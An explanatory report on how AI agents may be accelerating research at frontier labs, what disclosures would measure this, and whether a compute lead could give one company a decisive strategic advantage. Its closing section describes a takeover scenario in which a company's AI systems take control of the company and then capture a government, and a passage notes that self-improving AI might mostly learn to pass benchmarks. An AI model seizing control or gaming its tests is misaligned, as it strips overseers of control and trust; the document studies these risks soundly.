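About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If each had a whole H100, which is more than the earlier memory figures suggest it would need, together they would use less than 4% of the roughly 790,000 H100e that Anthropic may have been using for research at the end of 2025. By the spending method, a 4% share would give a loop strength of at most 0.16, even if efficiency grew tenfold a year. The estimate leaves out agents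 on other platforms, and larger models could need more than one chip per agent. Still, it suggests that agents used a small part of Anthropic's research computing, and that the company could run many more of them without giving up most of its experiments.

OpenAI has published how fast the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew, but not how large that share is. When it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it wrote that the share had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would still be negligible, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would bring the loop close to the threshold even if efficiency only triples each year.

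The growth also affects r, in the opposite direction. At the same pace, the share would grow 10,000-fold in a year, which couldn't continue for long. But if running agents took even 5% of OpenAI's research spending during such a surge, total research effort would be growing about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. With efficiency still tripling, r would fall from 1 to about 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues left the surge out of their calibration because they don't know the spending shares and their figure for efficiency growth dates from 2024.

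### What outsiders have found

The newest check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff. According to AP (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR was free to publish its general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remain very uncertain.

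Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. By his account, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and that development could speed up further by default.

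A doubled pace doesn't by itself show self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's other inputs also grew quickly. Its spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If research speed varies with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumed, five times the computing power would alone make research 2.2 times as fast. That probably overstates the effect, because prices rose, so computing power grew less than spending, and some of that growth is needed to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. But even if AI had caused the entire doubling, a feedback loop with a strength of 0.5 could eventually produce it.

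The doubling also does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for automated research in its own safety policy. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), the policy sets that threshold at two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year. METR's comparison is with the pace a year ago, which may already have been faster than in 2018–2024. McCandlish promised a further report on where the company stands against the policy.

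Progress visible from outside is harder to interpret. Forecasting AI Futures argues that Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of normal progress in two months, and asks whether this was a temporary jump or the start of a faster trend. One model isn't enough to tell. A company can also produce such a jump by training a much larger model, without any help from AI systems doing research.

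Tests of AI agents show quick early success followed by sharply diminishing returns. In July 2026 METR published an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

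Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where the agents soon strip the low branches and can't reach the rest. If the same holds in frontier research, running more agents for longer adds little, and the feedback depends on making each agent more capable. The agent results come from a single run on one small task, so the plateau could easily come at a different point for other models or problems.

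Other results are also mixed. In Cunningham and colleagues' summary, recent models beat people on optimisation problems even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. Reviewers in one study rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. But in 2026 Trehan and Chopra had AI systems attempt four research projects on their own, and found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and the execution.

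CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's published results when given its code and data. Anthropic reports that models went from reproducing about 20% of the results to saturating the test in 15 months. Reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which result to pursue. Anthropic also says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

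### Disclosures that would measure the loop

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would need.

| Quantity | What companies could publish |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, for r | The training compute of models released since 2024, including post-training |
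| Growth in research effort, for r | Yearly spending on research staff, experiments and running AI researchers, with the prices of each |
| Effect of a better model on research, for u | A randomised trial in which some teams get the better model |
| Effect of better algorithms on capability, for c | Efficiency gains measured at several sizes of training run |

The most useful disclosure would be how a company divides its research computing among training runs, experiments and internal AI agents. This would supply most of the data the spending method needs and replace the guess about OpenAI's 100-fold growth with an actual level of computing use. Quarterly disclosures would also show whether the company was shifting chips from experiments to agents, which would be an early sign of a compute bottleneck.

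Chan and colleagues propose nearly the same measure. They would break down a company's compute use into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of finished models and service to customers. A growing company uses more compute for everything, so they suggest comparing internal use with service to customers. If internal use grows faster, the company is probably automating more of its research. But it might instead have lost customers, so the absolute amounts matter too.

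Companies should be able to produce these figures, because they already track computing to control costs and plan capacity. Labelling each job consistently is harder. An experiment that an agent designs and launches, for example, could count as either an experiment or internal use, and two companies that labelled such experiments differently would report very different splits. Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies jobs as staff submit them.

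They also propose publishing computing costs as a percentage of all research spending. This would be simpler to calculate and less commercially sensitive than publishing how the company divides its computing power, but much less informative. If the percentage rose from 80 to 90, the company might be replacing staff with agents or just training a larger model, and only the division of computing power could show which.

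To learn whether chips limit research without running expensive trials, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Few managers could answer precisely enough for this to work. With equal weights on both inputs, doubling the researchers raises the pace by 41% if the elasticity of substitution is 1, 38% if it is 0.7 and 33% if it is 0.5.

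Anthropic has started to publish some figures on its computing. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research. These percentages help to show whether safety research is keeping up, but not how computing is divided between agents and experiments.

Competition is the main obstacle to fuller disclosure. Chan and colleagues rate information about how a company divides its computing power as highly sensitive, because rivals could learn how much the company has and how productively it uses it. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report on similar grounds, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up could help others go faster. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry. Anthropic says in *Measurements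 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators could check the figures without publishing the research behind them.

Even accurate figures might come too late to give much warning. Chan and colleagues point out that most of their measures record automation that has already happened. A company could automate nearly all of its research and see little acceleration because people still had to set the direction. Automating that last task might then greatly speed up progress while barely changing the published figures.

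## Whether the company with the most computing power would gain a decisive lead

If one company's research began to accelerate, its rivals would still have their own chips. Whether it could gain a permanent lead over them depends partly on how much research speeds up with more chips, and partly on how quickly its discoveries reach everyone else.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, the lead required depends on the holder's situation, so a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Even with the advantage, the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to attempt world domination, or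 might try and fail.

### Why a lead might last

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that if China could not get millions of chips, he expected the United States and its allies to be, for a time, the only ones with AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. Because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He presented this as a possibility for countries. He also expected several American companies to have the millions of chips, so the United States could gain a durable lead without any one company gaining one.

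Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest that if progress accelerated, a fairly small technical lead could give one company much more power over the world than another.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that one company could gain a decisive lead even if AI developed gradually. He imagined a change like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could probably have conquered them. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and technology companies quite often have leads that long. A company might also keep its lead more easily than Britain did, because spies and defectors would have only months or years to steal from one firm, whereas they had decades to steal from the whole British economy.

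Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, corrects an error in this argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, if every company relied only on its own discoveries, the leader's lead in time would stay the same. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas came from public research, that lead would shrink a great deal. Keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

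The correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because the same lead in time gives a larger advantage as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for the 30%. For comparison, OpenAI used between 11% and 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, though its share of research may have been different.

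A reader commenting on the review suggested that controlling more than half of the world's economic output would be enough for world domination, because anyone who did could probably win by ordinary military force. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was less than 0.1% of world output. A company would therefore need either enormous growth or a route to power that doesn't depend on economic size.

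### What twice the computing power buys

If, as Gan assumed, the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, a company with twice its rival's computing power would work about 1.41 times as fast. In a year it would make as much progress as the rival makes in about 17 months, a gain of about five months.

A lower exponent makes chips matter less. The researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected a tenfold cut to cause a 40% slowdown, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.22. The table compares the two assumptions, using Epoch AI's estimates of the December 2025 fleets.

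| Comparison | Ratio of computing power | Extra progress per year, exponent 0.5 | Extra progress per year, exponent 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's research fleets | 1.1 | 0.6 months | 0.3 months |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's whole fleets | 1.5 | 2.5 months | 1.1 months |
| Two imaginary companies | 2 | 5 months | 2 months |
| OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's whole fleets | 2.8 | 8.2 months | 3.1 months |
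| Two imaginary companies | 10 | 26 months | 8 months |

The first row matters most for self-improvement, and it relies on the earlier rough guess about research shares. One good idea could reverse an advantage of two or three weeks a year. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get the same result from less computing. Most of these improvements reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by a factor of 2, and a few by a factor of 10. A company that kept one of the tenfold improvements secret would gain more from it in training than OpenAI gains from having 2.8 times SpaceXAI's chips.

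The table also leaves out feedback. In the formula from the first section, feedback makes progress accelerate by itself if ε exceeds 1. If two companies start with equal algorithms and one has twice the chips, the company with more chips follows the same path as its rival 1.41 times as fast. After a year, it is where the rival will be five months later, whatever the value of ε, but the amount of progress in those five months depends on ε.

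Suppose the rival's algorithmic efficiency starts out doubling every year. The next table gives the leader's efficiency as a multiple of the rival's. In the last column, after a year the rival buys enough chips to match the leader's fleet.

| ε | After 12 months | After 18 months, leader still has twice the chips | After 18 months, fleets equal since month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 1.19 |
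| 1 | 1.33 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.64 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

When ε is 0.5, the leader runs into harder problems first, so its head start fades once the rival has as many chips. Even if the leader always has twice as many chips, its algorithms never become more than twice as efficient as the rival's. When ε is 1.5, the leader's head start keeps growing even after the rival has as many chips, because the company with better algorithms also finds new ones faster. Buying chips would no longer be enough for the rival to catch up.

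Even the gap of 3.3 is only about as large as the gain from a year of recent progress in algorithms. The gap would grow very quickly after that. Under the formula, the leader's efficiency becomes infinite after about two years, but real research would reach some limit first. If that limit were the same for everyone, the leader would slow down as it got close, and its rivals could catch up. How long the leader stays far ahead would then matter more than how far ahead it gets, since it might need only a short time to turn a technical lead into a lasting one.

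In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how much the time between successor models limits growth. If each improvement produces 1.5 times as much improvement in the next development cycle, and a cycle takes six months, the effect can multiply by at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 a year. Adding chips raises this limit only if it shortens the cycle.

A large fleet could be worth much more than the square root suggests if the best algorithms work only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results on transformers suggest. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

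C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing and capability equals T². A company with twice the training compute then has four times the capability. A rival that stole its algorithms would gain nothing from them until it had more chips. In such a world, secrets would matter little and fleet size would matter a great deal.

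### Progress that spreads

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that a project could do so in a short time by finding a few deep insights and building an AI that improved itself. Hanson answered that large advances usually consist of many small ones made by many people. He argued that a group that trades with others and borrows their ideas tends to outpace one that works alone, so a self-sufficient project would have to out-invent everyone else combined. He also expected a capable AI to need a vast stock of knowledge that no small team could collect.

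Both men were arguing about a small team, and neither pictured companies with a million chips. These companies buy their chips and much of their data from others, as Hanson would expect, but they try not to share their best algorithms. In Kokotajlo's car analogy, Hanson is claiming that the wind is strong. Its strength today depends partly on company policy, because a developer can decide how much of its research to publish.

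In Burtsev's model, the whole field could accelerate even if no single company could do so alone, a possibility that neither man's position covers. He measures feedback by a reproduction number, which is how much further improvement one improvement produces in the next cycle, after allowing for research getting harder. Improvements build on each other when this number is above 1, and their effects die away when it is below 1.

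Three imaginary companies show how sharing changes the result. An improvement at any of them produces 0.6 of a further improvement at the same company and 0.25 at each of the other two. Working alone, each company has a reproduction number of 0.6, and after ten cycles the effect of an improvement has shrunk to less than 1% of its original size. Together they have

0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1,

and after ten cycles the effect has grown about 2.6-fold. None of the three could cause this by itself, and in this symmetrical example none of them would pull away from the others.

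Burtsev simulates three arrangements with unequal participants. In the table, "AGI" means a broadly competent AI, and "superintelligence" means one that performs far better on the same tests.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to first AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open field with strong sharing | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
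| Competing blocs with some leakage | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 | 4.4 |

In this model, the open field gets from AGI to superintelligence fastest, despite having the lowest research effort. Among the closed laboratories, the leader starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1 and the others start below 1, so the gap between them gradually widens. Secrecy therefore increases the leader's advantage but slows the field. Burtsev chose all these inputs to separate the mechanisms, so the dates are not forecasts, and other inputs could change the order.

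In his basic model, extra computing power makes progress faster but does not by itself push the reproduction number above 1. A company with fewer chips could therefore overtake the one with the most if its models did more to improve their successors.

### Fleets, rankings and turnover

So far, a larger fleet of chips has not reliably produced a better model. In January 2025, press reports said the Chinese developer DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Yet Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 model came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Under the square-root assumption, DeepSeek would have worked at about 36% of OpenAI's pace. Without outside ideas, it would have fallen almost eight months further behind every year. A total lag of seven to ten months suggests that ideas from elsewhere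 helped it keep up, or that its own were unusually good. Amodei runs a competitor and might understate DeepSeek's results, but that would make the true lag even shorter.

The later comparison is similar. Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's computing power in December 2025, and in April 2026 its Mythos Preview advanced the frontier by more than eight months of normal progress. SpaceXAI, which had the smallest of the five chip fleets, had carried out the largest known training run, for Grok 4, without gaining a clear lead. These are only a few cases, and the fleets include chips used to serve customers. Companies with successful models also earn money to buy more chips, so the ranking of the fleets partly reflects how the companies' models ranked earlier.

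Epoch AI found that the lead on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. It also found that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the frontier by about four months. The low end of Kokotajlo's range is 0.3 years, or about 3.6 months, so seven weeks is well short of the range and four months is just inside it.

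Some of the turnover reflects release dates. When several companies are close together, whichever has just released a model tends to rank first, even if a rival has a better one nearly ready. The index also can't rank models that companies have not released. A developer that used its best model only for research could hold a long lead while appearing to fall behind.

Amodei had expected the gaps between companies to widen. He wrote in early 2025 that training models to reason through problems was so new that small sums still bought large gains, so several companies could make good reasoning models for the time being. He thought this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. Spending did rise enormously, but open models were still only about four months behind in mid-2026. Either the methods spread faster than he expected, or new methods kept offering large early gains for small sums.

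This record is little guide to what would happen under stronger feedback. When ε is below 1, head starts fade, so the formula predicts frequent changes of leader. If ε later rose above 1, the formula would predict growing gaps, and the 17 changes would have given no sign of this beforehand. Burtsev adds that a system just past the threshold may at first look like ordinary fast progress. Companies might keep overtaking one another for a while after leads had begun to compound.

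Companies could also become less willing to share. A company now earns money by selling access to its best model, and competitors can study what that model does. If using the model for research became more valuable than selling access to it, the company would have reason to keep it private. This would weaken the spread of ideas that Hanson relies on when it mattered most.

It is also unclear whether the four-month lag would stay the same in calendar time. If progress became ten times as fast and open models remained four months behind, they would be missing progress that takes more than three years at today's pace. If their developers sped up equally, the lag would shrink to about 12 days. The lag would be closer to 12 days if research tools were public, and closer to four months if automated researchers were kept private, or even longer if the open developers could not afford the chips to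 run their own.

### Better AI research and broader power

A company could be far ahead at improving algorithms and still gain little power outside its own field. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow AI capabilities from broad ones. Narrow capabilities help improve algorithms and are all that the feedback loop requires, while broad ones produce value in the wider economy.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if the strength of the loop, plus a second term, exceeds 1. The second term measures how the response of broad capabilities to better algorithms changes as the algorithms improve. Suppose the loop's strength is 1.2, so that algorithms improve faster and faster. If each further 1% of algorithmic efficiency weakens the response of broad capabilities by 0.3%, the second term is −0.3. The total is then 0.9, so broad progress slows down while narrow progress accelerates.

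Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in narrow areas where a computer can check the work, such as software and mathematics. They admit that narrow and broad acceleration can't be separated this cleanly. For example, a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from very little data while in use, which would quickly help with everything else.

Their best guess for the second term is about zero, because scores on Epoch's index have risen steadily with training compute over many orders of magnitude. But that index combines benchmarks, and Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that benchmarks measure the relevant abilities. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench,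 a programming test. An AI that improved itself against such tests might mostly learn to pass them.

Reed's main argument is that models become good at what they can practise, and that most of the data they would need does not exist. The internet holds a huge amount of actual code, but for negotiating a treaty or running a company it holds mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed argues that more efficient learning would not help where there is nothing to learn from, and that simulations would also fail, because in a market the data comes from people whose preferences nobody knows until they act. Reed warns that the essay makes "bombastic claims", and its central point about data is partly a guess.

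If Reed is right, a company that withdrew its products and used all its chips for research would lose access to the experience its models needed. Deployment would improve models as well as bring in revenue, and organisations with records of real work could bargain with AI developers. Automated researchers might be able to build a model that learns quickly on the job and so needs little data in advance, but Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without varied real problems to test it on.

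Reed's argument is weakest for abilities that consist mostly of coding, such as breaking into computer systems. A company far ahead in that ability might have considerable power over governments even if it couldn't run a business well. That would be dangerous, but still some way from world domination.

### Chips that belong to rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, partly from companies that develop competing models. If either began to gain a lead, it would depend on its suppliers' willingness to keep renting chips to it.

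A company that rents chips to a competitor can close a gap quickly by taking them back, because each chip it reclaims reduces the competitor's fleet and enlarges its own. Suppose a company uses 2 million H100e, a quarter of them rented from a rival that uses 1 million itself. If the rival takes back those 500,000, both have 1.5 million. Under the square-root assumption, the first company goes from 1.41 times its rival's pace to the same pace after losing only a quarter of its chips.

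Most of Anthropic's contracts would prevent such a sudden withdrawal, though the SpaceXAI agreement allows one with 90 days' notice. Contracts also depend on courts and governments to enforce them. A supplier that believed its customer was about to gain a decisive advantage might prefer to break the agreement and pay damages. But a customer with much better models could offer its suppliers a share of the gains, and they might prefer to cooperate.

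Companies also need local and national consent to build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects worth $85 billion fell through over three years. Amazon's New Carlisle site cost roughly $50,000 per H100e. At that price, $85 billion would have paid for about 1.7 million H100e, nearly as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

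For such reasons, some people who take the idea of a decisive advantage seriously still doubt that a company could hold one. Kokotajlo reports that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doesn't expect this of a company. Kokotajlo replies that he imagines a company gaining control of the American government, not fighting the United States. It would do this through lobbying and activism that AI makes far more effective, probably after its own AI systems had taken control of the company. He thinks small groups have often captured larger ones. This route would need few chips beyond those the company already had, but it would need political and persuasive skill, the kind of ability Reed thinks AI can't develop inside a data centre.
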